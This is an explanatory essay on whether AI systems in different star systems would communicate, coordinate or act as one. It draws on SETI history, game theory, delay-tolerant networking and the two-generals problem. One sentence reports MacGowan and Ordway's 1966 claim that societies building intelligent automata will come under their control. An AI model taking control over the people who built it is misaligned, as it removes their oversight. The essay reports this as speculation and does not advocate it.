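# Would AI systems on different planets coordinate, and why?

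## The question and the distances involved

Scientists and philosophers have asked since about 1960 whether intelligent systems on different planets would communicate, and whether they would then act together. In many versions of the question, the systems are artificial intelligences (AIs) built by people, other beings or earlier machines. Nobody has observed a network of such systems. The debate is about what they would have reason to do within the limits of physics. It draws on astronomy, philosophy and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

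Here, a node is one intelligent system, or one society of them, at one place in the network. Nodes coordinate when they choose actions that fit what the others do, as drivers do when they keep to the same side of the road. They cooperate when each accepts a loss or gives up a gain, and all are better off if they all do so.

Whether AI systems on different planets would coordinate depends heavily on where they came from. They may form one lineage, descended from a single origin, as all AIs that trace back to Earth would. In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, Hein and Baxter (2018) describe how such a lineage might begin, sorting AI probes into four types. An Explorer carries out a science mission that its builders fixed in advance. A Philosopher devises its own research and may build replicas of itself to send to other stars, so one launch could grow into a family of nodes.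 A Founder prepares a habitat for people, and an Ambassador handles first contact with another intelligence. Nodes of one lineage would start out with the same design, language and records of the past, but would have difficulty staying alike.

Nodes of independent origin were built by different civilisations and have no common history. They would have to discover each other, find a channel, work out a language and guess at each other's motives. The two cases can overlap. For example, an Ambassador probe belongs to Earth's lineage, but its only job is to deal with someone outside it. An argument that holds between copies of one program may still not hold between strangers, so it matters which case each argument covers.

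### Three scales of delay

No signal travels faster than light. The one-way delay is the time light takes to travel from one node to another. The round-trip delay is twice that, and it is the shortest time in which a node can send a question and receive the answer.

| Separation | One-way delay | Round-trip delay | Questions answered in a century, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth to Mars | about 3 to 22 minutes | about 6 to 44 minutes | more than a million |
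| Sun to the nearest star | about 4.2 years | about 8.4 years | 11 |
| Across the Galaxy | about 100,000 years | about 200,000 years | none |

The figure for Mars varies because both planets move. *Bitcoin as an Interplanetary Monetary Standard with Proof-of-Transit Timestamping* (Puente and Puente, 2025) describes how the delay would affect Bitcoin, a digital currency whose shared ledger gains a new block of transactions about every ten minutes. Because an answer could arrive up to 44 minutes after the question, computers on the two planets could not stay synchronized enough to compete to add blocks. They could still check the ledger, make payments locally and settle accounts between planets later.

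A Mars rover that meets something new can stop and wait for orders, as Hein and Baxter point out. A probe at Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, would wait more than eight years for them, so it has to decide for itself. Across the whole Galaxy, ordinary conversation is impossible, but contact is still possible. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026), a review of the ways to look for alien technology, calculates that a craft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would cross the Galaxy in a million years, and so could have crossed it 4,500 times since the Earth formed.

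A lineage can choose how far apart to place its nodes, but the distances between nodes of independent origin depend on how common such nodes are. Ronald Bracewell, a radio scientist at Stanford University, calculated this relation in *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities* (1960). He assumed that ten billion stars in the Galaxy could host life. If ten million of them now host a technology more advanced than ours, the nearest is about 100 light years away. If only a thousand do, the nearest is about 2,000 light years away.

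He then related the distance between societies to how long they last. If a likely star takes on average T = 5 billion years to produce one advanced society, which lasts L years, then in a steady state the share of likely stars that host a society at any moment is p = L/T. With ten million societies among ten billion likely stars, p is one in a thousand and L is 5 million years, enough for some 25,000 round trips of 200 years each. With a thousand societies, p is one in ten million and L is 500 years. A round trip to the nearest neighbour would then take 4,000 years, eight times the lifetime of the society that sent the question.

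The pessimistic result depends on the assumption that every likely star eventually has a society. If only one in a thousand ever does, the same thousand societies would last 500,000 years each on average, long enough for more than a hundred exchanges. Bracewell allowed for a few durable societies that had escaped the usual causes of collapse and found each other through lucky spacing. He also warned that his curve was accurate only to within a factor of ten.

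### Where the idea came from

The modern search for extraterrestrial signals began in 1959, when the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed listening at a radio frequency that hydrogen atoms emit. Bracewell thought the plan unpromising. He argued that an advanced society with a thousand candidate stars around it was unlikely to run a thousand powerful transmitters for years, and that for most of the Earth's history nobody here could have heard them. He expected such a society to send probes instead, each with a store of information and a computer able to converse on the spot.

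Bracewell also proposed a network in the same two-page paper. He wrote that advanced societies have probably joined in a galaxy-wide chain of communication, that they "act in concert" to avoid searching the same stars twice, and that humanity would join the chain at its first contact. This was a supposition based only on the age and size of the Galaxy, though he did suggest that some unexplained radio echoes of the 1920s might come from a probe. Centauri Dreams' *Thinking about Bracewell Probes* (2026), which follows the idea from the 1960 paper to Bracewell's 1974 book *The Galactic Club*, reports that a later attempt to attribute those echoes to a probe has since been refuted.

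Harrison, in *Networking with Our Galactic Neighbors*, described how such a club might grow. Two societies make contact, each keeps searching, and the club adds single societies or groups that have already found one another. If eligible societies were only 30 light years apart, a galaxy like ours would hold 300 million potential members.

Bracewell wrote of "communities" but did not say what kind of beings belonged to them. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), the historian of astronomy Steven Dick traces the history of the argument that old communities would consist of machines. In 1966, Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway argued that any society that develops highly intelligent automata must expect to come under their control. That same year, Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan remarked that slow radio contact, though unsatisfying for beings who live for decades, would suit very long-lived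 beings much better.

Dick argues from three premises. Sun-like stars are old enough for intelligence elsewhere to have a lead of billions of years over ours. A technological civilisation may last far longer than the century or so that ours has managed. Culture also changes much faster than biology, so a society that can raise its own intelligence will do so, or suffer for failing to. Dick concludes that a civilisation more than about a thousand years into its electronic age has almost certainly become a civilisation of machines. He estimates that one in a million civilisations is still biological, dividing a biological phase of a thousand years by a billion years of machine life. The estimate is only as reliable as the assumed billion years, and Dick concedes that no accepted theory of cultural evolution supports the extrapolation.

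Even if he is right about the machines, they would not necessarily form a network. The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio, in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, also expect most alien intelligence to be electronic. They add that natural selection would not have shaped such minds, so they need not be expansionist or aggressive and might spend a billion years in quiet contemplation. The computer pioneer John McCarthy (1974), in *Possible Forms of Intelligence*, wondered whether high intelligences would differ enough to interest each other.

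More recently, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) proposed in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that if people build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), it may join a "cosmic host" of powerful minds that already exist. The new member may then be a machine that humanity made, whereas in Bracewell's picture humanity itself joins the club.

### Two kinds of game

Suppose two nodes have agreed to run relay stations for each other's messages. Running a relay takes resources, and each node would rather use the other's than run its own. If both keep the agreement, each gets a payoff of 3. If both break it, each gets 1. If only one breaks it, that node gets 5 and the other gets 0. The table lists A's payoff first.

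| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. If B cooperates, node A gets 5 by defecting rather than 3, and if B defects, A gets 1 by defecting rather than 0. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1, when both could have had 3. Taking turns defecting would also be worse than cooperating, since each node would get a total of 5 over two rounds instead of 6.

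Game theorists call a set of choices an equilibrium when no player could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is stable, but it can be bad for every player. Mutual defection, for example, is the only equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma played once.

Choosing a radio frequency, by contrast, is a pure coordination game. Two nodes that have never been in touch each pick a frequency, and each gets a payoff of 1 if they pick the same one and 0 if they do not. Neither has any reason to cheat, and each possible match is an equilibrium, but neither knows which frequency the other will pick. Bracewell's 1974 chapter *Interstellar Probes* gives the odds for a similar problem. If two societies each have a thousand stars to choose from, the chance that one listens towards the other just when the other transmits towards it is one in a million.

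The usual remedy is a focal point, or Schelling point after the economist Thomas Schelling, which is an option that stands out enough for each side to expect the other to expect it. Cocconi and Morrison chose hydrogen's frequency, 1.42 gigahertz, because hydrogen is the most abundant element and any astronomer should know the frequency. Later writers widened the choice to the quiet band between that line and one from hydroxyl at 1.67 gigahertz, called the "water hole" because hydrogen and hydroxyl together make water. Vidal and colleagues also list proposals for timing, such as transmitting when a supernova appears. A focal point works only if both sides settle on the same one, and the number of rival proposals, all of them from humans, suggests that this may be difficult.

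Real problems can combine the two games. Harrison says neighbouring societies form a minimal kind of union if they merely agree to reserve some frequencies for interstellar messages. Choosing the frequencies is a coordination problem, but keeping them clear may become a prisoner's dilemma if a society would gain by filling them with its own traffic while the others hold back.

The dilemma changes if the two relay-keepers play it repeatedly, each cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for good. A relay-keeper that cheats gains 2 once, by taking 5 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later round, by getting 1 instead of 3. If later rounds counted as much as the present one, the next round would cancel the gain and the one after that would leave the cheat worse off. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium, because each relay-keeper would lose future payoffs by defecting.

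Cooperation between selfish nodes in a repeated game depends on three conditions. Each node must be able to see what the other did. There must be no last round that both know of, because both would defect in that round, having nothing left to lose, and the same reasoning would lead them to defect in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Later rounds must also count for enough. This depends on the length of a round as well as the number of rounds, because the discount rate measures how much less a gain counts for each year of delay, whether from impatience or from the chance that the relationship ends. Even when all three conditions hold, permanent defection is also an equilibrium, so the theory shows only that cooperation is possible.

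### What there is to go on

Some claims in this field are theorems, which are certain but apply only to players who meet their assumptions. For example, anyone can check from the four payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma that mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round.

Simulations let researchers study cases too complex for proof. Harrison cites simulated worlds in which states that started no wars but joined defensive alliances outlived the aggressive ones. Such findings depend on the simulation's rules, and a rule that lets allies learn of an attack immediately would not hold between stars.

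Researchers also run experiments with language-model agents, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then pursue a task over many steps. They give the agents the payoffs of a game and record what the agents choose. Of the available sources of evidence, only these experiments observe real AI systems, but the systems come from one planet, learned from human writing and act within human experiments. Philosophical argument applies most widely, including to minds unlike any on Earth, but there is the least evidence to check it against.

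Searches for alien technology have produced many null results, some ambiguous candidates and no confirmed detection, so we have no known case to study. Vidal and colleagues report that one laser search at the Keck Observatory covered 5,600 stars and found nothing. Michael Hart and Frank Tipler took the lack of visitors as proof that we are alone, since even slow travellers should have filled the Galaxy by now. Vidal and colleagues reject this inference because hardly anyone has looked systematically for probes or their traces. The null results are evidence against powerful beacons aimed at us from the stars that astronomers have watched, but much weaker evidence against a network whose members talk only to each other, because a telescope can pick up a laser message only if it is in the beam.

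## Communication, coordination, cooperation and unity told apart

The term "interstellar network" could describe anything from two nodes that have only noticed each other to a thousand machines that act as one. The possible relations between these extremes can be roughly ordered so that each requires something the previous one does not.

| Relation | What it newly requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
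| Detecting another node | One node picks up a sign of the other | A telescope records the waste heat of a relay station |
| Exchanging information | Both nodes send, and both can read what arrives | Two nodes swap star catalogues |
| Sharing a convention | Each node acts on what it expects the other to do | Both use the same radio frequency |
| Cooperating at a cost | Each gives up a gain that it could have kept | Each runs a relay for the other's messages |
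| Following a common policy | All keep to a rule that covers cases still to come | Every node passes on any distress call |
| Acting as one agent | One procedure makes decisions for all the nodes, and they carry them out | The nodes close one relay to save power for another |

Detection can be entirely one-sided. The node that somebody detects may know nothing about it, and may have died out since the light left.

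Two nodes can exchange information only if both last long enough to send and receive it. Short messages convey too little to justify the long wait, so Vidal and colleagues suggest sending something like a large language model. Billions of people could question it for years while the next one was on its way.

A convention also requires expectations about what the other node will do. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's framework, as outlined in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Norms in the Wild*, the expectation that others will conform may be enough to keep a convention going. Two nodes can exchange information without sharing a convention if each broadcasts in its own code and deciphers the other's, and they can share a convention before exchanging anything if they choose the same focal point. The ladder therefore ranks the relations by how much each demands, and two nodes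 need not reach them in that order.

In the relay game, a node that expects its partner to cooperate still does better by defecting, so expectations about behaviour are not enough to secure cooperation when it means giving something up. In Bicchieri's account of social norms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes it, people prefer to follow a norm if they expect others to follow it and believe that others think it ought to be followed. Nodes would need that second kind of belief or some other reason not to cheat, such as the prospect of future dealings.

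A common policy must also cover cases that nobody has met yet, and nodes that agree on the rule may apply it differently. The philosopher Michael Bratman gives the example of two people who intend to paint a house together, although one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, Bratman argues that they share an intention only if each also intends their detailed plans to fit together, and that a lucky fit is not enough. Two nodes might likewise agree to leave inhabited planets alone, although only one of them counts microbes as inhabitants. If the nodes are in different star systems, they could need decades to settle the difference.

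Acting together does not by itself turn a group into an agent, and the members of a group agent need not share its aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the United States funding physics to win the space race. A graduate student who took up rocket research for the money might not care about the race. An interstellar agent could also include nodes that did their local work without caring about its goals, but it would need a way to make decisions for the whole and have distant parts carry them out. Bostrom leaves open whether the members of his cosmic host would work against each other, be fully unified, or fall somewhere in between.

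### Cases that are hard to place

Two AIs might trade archives for centuries while racing to settle the same star. They would be cooperating over one thing and competing over another, so no single term describes the whole relationship. Sending an archive takes power, and if each AI would rather receive without sending, the trade may be a prisoner's dilemma, in which case keeping it up is cooperation and not just communication. They can do this even if their motives differ, just as politicians from rival parties can pass a law together when each finds the other's reasons unacceptable.

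Two AIs that never signal each other may still be coordinating if each keeps out of the other's territory. If each stays away only while it expects the other to do the same, they share a convention, which they could have formed just by watching each other. If each stays away because the stars in between have few resources, they only share a habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats brushing teeth in the morning as a shared habit rather than a norm, because people do it whether or not they expect others to.

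Avoidance can be a way to escape a norm. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunters among the Ik people went out alone so they would not have to share their catch. An AI might similarly keep its distance from a neighbour to avoid owing it help. A distant astronomer who saw a gap between the AIs' territories could not tell from the gap alone whether they had a convention, a norm or no relation at all.

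A thousand identical copies of one AI may behave alike without consulting each other. The philosopher John Searle imagined people scattered around a park who all run to a shelter when it starts to rain. A dance troupe performing in the park might make the same movements, but only the dancers would be acting together, because each would run as part of something they all intended to do. Copies that merely respond in the same way to the same conditions are not acting together either, like the people caught in the rain.

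Copies that behave alike can also fail to coordinate. If all thousand independently pick the same nearby star to settle, they will all arrive at a star with room for only one. To spread out, they would need a rule that sent them to different places, such as one based on numbers assigned before they left. A copy could still treat its own decision as evidence of what the others will decide. Such correlated choices might support cooperation without any signal.

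Bostrom likewise describes two ways a cosmic host could become cohesive. Its members might converge on similar preferences because similar forces shaped their development, or they might start with different preferences and coordinate, either through contact or by modelling each other's choices. Convergence could make coordination easier but would not replace it, since two members with exactly the same preferences may each want the same star for itself.

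### Norms and domination

If a rule survives only because one node can force it on the others while losing almost nothing itself, the relation is domination, even though the weaker nodes can look like partners in a common policy. Nodes that share a norm follow it because each expects the others to, and they maintain it by holding each other to it or by showing restraint in return.

Suppose a powerful node forbids mining near inhabited planets. If it mines there itself whenever it likes and the others obey out of fear, it dominates them. If it also stays away because it expects the others to follow the rule as long as it does, they have a norm. The weaker nodes' behaviour when nobody can see or reach them is better evidence of which case applies than the existence of penalties, because nodes may also back a norm with penalties.

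Unequal power does not determine whether a party has a moral reason to comply with others' wishes. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller in a sleeping compartment whose companions all want the window kept open. The traveller is strong enough to overrule them but may have a moral reason to respect their wishes. Bostrom also defines cosmic norms broadly enough to include "rules embedded in behavioral equilibria". Such an equilibrium can rest on fear, in which case the weaker side may have a prudent reason to obey without having a moral one.

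Obedience is not always cooperation, because cooperation leaves everyone better off. If a node would get 1 by going its own way and gets 0 by handing over tribute, the arrangement leaves it worse off, even if the result is orderly. It complies only because the stronger node would make it even worse off for refusing. Carrying out that threat over interstellar distances takes a lot of resources, so a rule that is easy to impose on a neighbouring planet might need willing partners a hundred light years away.

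### The argument that distance rules out a single culture

Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, argue that no species could remain a single culture once it had spread among the stars. They were planning a search for the waste heat of very large civilisations in other galaxies, and their argument came out of a dispute about why no aliens have come here. Michael Hart objected in 1975 to explanations based on what aliens want. He argued that the inhabitants of one planet might have had no interest in travel in 600,000 BC but could have changed their minds a thousand years later, and that such an explanation would also require other species to stay at home.

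Wright and colleagues use the term "monocultural fallacy" for the mistake of taking an explanation that might be true of one culture and applying it to every culture of every species throughout history. They add that even a single species has more than one culture. Most Europeans before the fifteenth century had little or no inclination to cross the Atlantic, but small groups of Europeans reached the Americas twice.

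The fallacy is a serious problem for any theory that allows no exceptions. If a theory requires every civilisation to have agreed to leave the Earth alone, one dissenter would refute it. The claim that many nodes would form a network is less vulnerable, because a network can survive if some nodes refuse to join.

The argument about distance starts from the premise that a culture depends on coordination and collective action, which become harder when messages are slow and military force is far away. European colonies developed cultures of their own, and some remained obedient only because the home country paid to send soldiers across an ocean. Radio can make the culture of one planet more uniform, but it is too slow to do the same for planets orbiting different stars. Wright and colleagues conclude that a single culture becomes impossible once the light delay is a substantial fraction of a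 lifetime, or much longer than the time in which cultures change. They write that an interstellar Napoleon could not hope to control colonies more than one "light-lifetime" away. For a ruler who lived 80 years, that would be 80 light years, less than a thousandth of the width of the Galaxy.

They call the result a "supercivilization", a large number of distinct cultures that share features because of a common origin, not coordination. They compare it to the early humans who spread out from Africa on foot, in tribes that had no way to maintain a unifying culture. The members of a supercivilization could be as alike as the copies that all chose the same star and still have no way to act together.

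In terms of the ladder, this is an argument against acting as one agent and, to a lesser degree, against a common policy that needs regular revision. Wright and colleagues go further than their premises support when they say that any social coordination would be impossible. Slow messages make collective action harder, but two nodes can keep to an agreed radio frequency for ten thousand years without consulting each other again.

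### What long-lived machines would change

The argument compares the communication delay set by the speed of light with how long a ruler or society lasts and how quickly its culture changes. The speed of light is the same for every kind of mind, but the other two quantities are not. Either comparison is enough to support the conclusion, so a lineage would avoid it only if neither comparison applied.

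An AI that ran for a million years could wait for an answer from any star in the Galaxy, since light would travel ten times the Galaxy's width in that time.

Long life does not guarantee slow change. If a human culture changes beyond recognition in 200 years and a society of AIs changes a thousand times as fast, the AI society would change beyond recognition about every ten weeks. A message from Alpha Centauri would arrive about 21 such changes out of date. These AIs would be harder to unite than human colonies at the same distance, even if each AI lived forever. Only a lineage both long-lived and slow to change would be an exception to this argument, and whether a lineage could keep its values steady for that long is a separate question.

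Long life does little to help a ruler control distant colonies by force. A ruler 50 light years from a rebellious colony would hear of the revolt 50 years after it began, and any fleet would need at least another 50 years to get there. The rebels would have at least a century to prepare, and rebels who think fast could do more in that time.

Even living beings might escape the limit on lifetimes without living any longer by their own clocks, because clocks moving close to the speed of light run slow compared with clocks on planets. In *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, Reiss and Feng (2025) calculate that a civilisation with the full power output of one star could put its whole population on ships whose clocks ran 10,000 times slower. Crossing the Galaxy, which they take to be 87,400 light years wide, would then take less than nine years of ship time. Since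 everyone would travel this way, nobody would return to find that their friends had died thousands of years before.

The proposal uses only established physics, but the engineering is far beyond current human ability, and Reiss and Feng warn that such fast ships would be easy to destroy. It would stretch out both lifetimes and cultural change, as measured in planetary years, so it answers both parts of the argument. An AI might get the same effect more easily by running slowly or pausing between messages. Either way, all the nodes would have to slow down together, because a node that did not would live through 10,000 years for each year the others did.

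### Nodes of independent origin

A supercivilization at least begins with a common culture. Nodes of independent origin would have to get one from somewhere, and one proposal is that the first civilisation in the Galaxy passed its norms to the second, the second to the third, and so on. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, tested whether light is fast enough for this "chain of culture". For each civilisation and the next to appear, the astrophysicist Duncan Forgan calculated

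H = c²t² − d²

where c is the speed of light, t the time between their appearances and d the distance between them. If H is positive, a signal from the older civilisation can arrive before the younger one is able to receive it. If H is negative, the younger one develops its own customs first. In other words, the gap in years must be greater than the distance in light years. In a simulated Galaxy with few civilisations, the chain broke at least once in each of 30 runs.

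A broken chain could still leave large groups with common norms, so Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, counted the groups. With 500 civilisations, a single Galaxy-wide club formed only if civilisations lasted more than about 250,000 years on average, and it formed more easily if they appeared close together in time. One exceptionally old civilisation was not enough to unite the rest. Long-lived AIs could meet the lifetime condition, but they could not control when other civilisations arose.

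These simulations could overestimate unity, because they count two civilisations as connected if a signal could have arrived in time, whether or not anyone sent it or noticed it. They could also underestimate it, because civilisations that grew up apart could still agree on norms after they met. Forgan accepts that separate groups might later reach a common position, but thinks that if a single culture covered the Galaxy, some groups had most likely imposed it on others by political or military means. That would be domination, and the groups in charge would face the same delays as the interstellar Napoleon.

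## What distance does to messages, agreement and shared norms

Two nodes can agree on very little until their messages get through, and the ordinary Internet's way of delivering messages is poorly suited to such long distances. Before one computer sends data to another, it usually requests a connection, waits for the other to accept, and then confirms. Light takes 4.2 years to travel between the Sun and the nearest star, so the first piece of data would arrive 12.6 years after the opening request. Each lost piece would take at least another 8.4 years to replace, because the receiver would have to report the loss and wait for a new copy.

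### Networks that do not wait for replies

Vidal and colleagues advise against any interstellar protocol that relies on long sessions or repeated acknowledgements. They point to delay-tolerant networking, which engineers developed for an interplanetary internet and have since tested on the Moon. The sender packs a message into a bundle with everything needed to deliver it and passes the bundle to a relay. If the next link is closed, perhaps because a planet is in the way, the relay stores the bundle and forwards it when the link opens. A relay can also take over responsibility for delivery, so the sender does not have to keep a copy and wait for confirmation.

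Relays make lost data quicker to replace, though they do not shorten the whole journey. Scientific American's *The Interstellar Internet* describes a string of a thousand or more probes between here and Alpha Centauri, with gaps of a few hundred times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A relay that received a damaged bundle could get another copy from its neighbour in a little over three days, because the request would cross only one gap. At one launch every ten years or so, the string would take tens of thousands of years to lay out.

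On a link without relays, the sender has to include in the message whatever the receiver needs to repair it. McConnell (2021), in *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, recommends cutting a transmission into segments that the receiver can put in order, each with enough redundancy for the receiver to find and correct errors alone. The simplest method is to send everything three times and have the receiver take a majority vote, but this triples the length. Better codes use arithmetic to add less. For example, if a sender transmits 4, 7 and their sum, 11, a receiver that loses any one of the three numbers can work it out from the other two, and the message is only 50% longer.

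Such codes work better between nodes of one lineage than between strangers. Data compressed and protected this way looks like random noise to anyone who does not know the method, and McConnell thinks a stranger would find the method nearly impossible to guess. He suggests that the sender first teach a simple programming language through worked arithmetic examples, then transmit the decoding program in that language. Nodes of one lineage could skip the lesson because they would have the same decoder from the start.

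Payments between planets could also work without quick replies. Puente and Puente propose that Mars run its own ledger, with units backed one for one by bitcoin, so that people there can pay each other locally and settle with Earth later. Settlement would be asynchronous, meaning that neither planet's ledger would have to wait for the other's.

A payment from one planet to the other would be conditional on proof that arrived before a deadline, and the deadline would have to allow for the round trip. Puente and Puente measure the extension in Bitcoin's ten-minute blocks:

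extra blocks = (round-trip delay + allowance for interruptions) ÷ 10 minutes, rounded up

With a round trip of 44 minutes and an hour's allowance, the extension is 11 blocks. If an operator on Earth already allows 144 blocks, or one day, the deadline would grow to about 26 hours. For the nearest star, the same formula would add about 440,000 blocks, and the money could be tied up for more than eight years.

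Traders might also dispute whether a message met its deadline. In the proposed system, each relay signs a receipt recording when the message arrived and left. Each receipt includes a code computed from the previous receipt, so nobody can remove a relay from the record unnoticed. The record is still only as reliable as the relays' clocks and operators. Puente and Puente want the relays along a route to belong to different organisations so that they cannot easily collude.

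### Sending a mind instead of a message

Conversation is harder to adapt to long delays than payment is, because each question may depend on the last answer. Bracewell's solution was a probe that could converse at its destination. *Engineering an Interstellar Communications Network by Deploying Relay Probes* (2022) lists further advantages that Gertz collected. A probe with an AI on board could learn a planet's languages from its broadcasts before making contact, and could judge whether the inhabitants were dangerous. It could also condense what it learned before reporting home, which would save a lot of time on a slow link.

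A node could avoid the probe's long flight by transmitting only the mind. Hein and Baxter describe a "traveling AI" that moves at the speed of light between computers at different stars, adapting to each new place before it returns or goes on to the next. It would need a suitable computer at its destination, which a lineage could send ahead but strangers would have to build from instructions.

Transmitting an envoy with the authority to agree terms could save a lot of time. Suppose that two nodes at neighbouring stars, 4.2 light years apart, need twenty rounds of offers and answers to reach a deal. By message, this would take 168 years. An envoy would arrive after 4.2 years and bargain on the spot, and its report would take another 4.2 years to reach home. The total delay would be 8.4 years plus the time spent bargaining, however many rounds it took.

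The envoy would know only what its senders knew when they transmitted it. If they changed their plans a year later, it might agree to terms they no longer wanted, and they would not find out for years. Senders who transmit a mind therefore delegate decisions to it instead of discussing them, which works best when they can predict what they will want.

A mind would also take a long time to send between stars. In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Let Humanity Talk to Alien Civilizations*, Franck Marchis and Ignacio López-Francos make a proposal similar to Vidal's to send a language model. Their example is Llama-3-70B, an openly available model of about 130 gigabytes. They expect current technology to send only about 100 bits per second between stars, so the model would take some 330 years to transmit. In that time, two nodes at neighbouring stars could exchange 39 questions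 and answers one after another. A version compressed to a few gigabytes would take less than 20 years, and much more powerful lasers could cut the time further.

Even much smaller programs can partly replace a conversation. McConnell estimates that a simulation of the thousand most important bodies in a solar system would fit into less than 100 kilobytes, which would take a little over two hours to send at 100 bits per second. The receivers could run it forwards and backwards to find answers the senders had never written down.

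The recipients would have to trust the envoy before running it. McConnell points out that people may be able to run a program without understanding how it works or what it is for, and he urges caution about where they let an alien intelligence run. Using computers with no outside connections would reduce the danger, but an isolated envoy would be of little use as a negotiator. Copies of one AI might have less to fear from each other's envoys, as long as they could check where the envoys came from.

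### Faster thought and longer waits

Faster minds would not necessarily cope better with distance. They would write and read messages sooner, but the signal would take just as long to arrive, and they would have more time to think while they waited. A mind that ran 1,000 times faster than a human one would experience the 4.2 years a signal takes to reach the nearest star as 4,200 years.

| Link | One-way delay | The same delay as experienced by a mind 1,000 times faster than ours |
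|---|---|---|
| Opposite sides of the Earth | about 0.07 seconds | just over a minute |
| Earth to Mars | about 3 to 22 minutes | about 2 to 15 days |
| Sun to the nearest star | about 4.2 years | about 4,200 years |
| Across the Galaxy | about 100,000 years | about 100 million years |

If the interstellar Napoleon thought at this speed and experienced 80 years in all, its whole reign would fit into 29 days. In that time, light would cover about a fiftieth of the distance to the nearest star. The AI could pause between messages to avoid experiencing the wait, but it would give up whatever it could have done in the meantime.

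Delay can divide even a single mind if it is large enough. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting where about 25 researchers discussed "Dyson Minds", hypothetical AIs made of swarms of computers that draw power from a star or a giant black hole. A larger swarm can collect more power, and its computers can sit far enough from a bright source to avoid overheating, but signals take longer to travel between its parts. A signal would take about ten minutes to cross a swarm around a star like the Sun, which would feel like a week to a mind running at 1,000 times human speed. Crossing a swarm around the black hole at the centre of a galaxy would take between days and several years.

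Curtis and colleagues suggest that delay may matter more than power in determining whether such a system thinks as one mind or as a loose federation. Workshop participants expected it to need several "rates of cognition". Each region would do most of its thinking alone and share results only when others needed them, while a slower layer spanning the whole swarm would set goals for the faster ones. The workshop did not test any of these designs, but the speed of light limits all of them. Like the largest swarms, a network spanning several stars could share plans that change slowly, but its parts would be too far apart to follow a single train of thought.

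Some data might be carried by ship. In a swarm 3.3 light years in radius around a black hole of ten million solar masses, a computer at the edge would take about 30,000 years to orbit once. Curtis and colleagues calculate that a ship on such an orbit could match a radio link of a few billion bits per second if it carried about a zettabyte, or a trillion gigabytes. Nodes might therefore ship whole archives and keep radio for urgent messages.

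### The two generals

Even when every message gets through, two nodes may have no agreement they can safely act on. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explain why with a puzzle from the 1970s. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. If they attack together they will win, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only through a messenger, who takes an hour to cross the valley and may be captured on the way.

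General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn. A will not attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends the messenger back with a confirmation. B knows that A is waiting for this confirmation and so will not attack without knowing that it arrived, which means A must confirm it in turn. A then needs to know whether that message arrived. Even if the messenger ran back and forth all night without being caught, the generals would never reach a point at which both could safely attack.

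No cleverer plan would help. Suppose some plan guaranteed a joint attack after a certain number of deliveries. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general may attack alone under the plan, the other must attack even if that message is lost. The plan would therefore work without the last message. By the same reasoning, each earlier message can be removed until none are left. But then B has never heard of the plan and cannot be relied on to attack.

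*A computer scientist looks at game theory* treats the generals as a team with identical interests, playing against an environment that controls the messenger, so selfishness does not explain their failure. Two copies of one AI with exactly the same goals would have the same difficulty if they communicated only through such a messenger.

AI systems on different planets lack what Halpern and Moses call common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds at most one step to this sequence, so no finite number of messages can complete it.

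The later steps can make a practical difference. Suppose Alice and Bob both have muddy foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Both know that somebody is muddy, but Alice does not know that Bob knows it, because if her own forehead were clean, he would see no mud. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both answer no. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons in the same way. Both already knew what their father announced, but they could not have solved the puzzle without the announcement. They also could not have solved it if he had whispered the same thing to each of them in secret.

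A network of narrow laser beams is like the whispering father. Each node may receive the same news, but the nodes cannot base plans on what the others know unless the message or an earlier rule makes clear who else receives it.

### Lost messages, uncertain timing and long delay

The generals' problem is that a message may never arrive. Halpern and Moses prove that when delivery is not guaranteed, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages. So under any plan that guarantees the generals never attack separately, they never attack at all. They could not even be certain that if one attacked, the other would eventually attack too.

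High probability is much easier to achieve than certainty. If each copy of a message has a one in ten chance of being lost, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten copies is one in ten billion. The losses may not be independent, since a broken receiver would miss every copy. The acceptable risk also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A general who attacks alone loses an army, but a node that moves to a new radio frequency can keep a receiver on the old one for a few decades in case the other node didn't receive the announcement.

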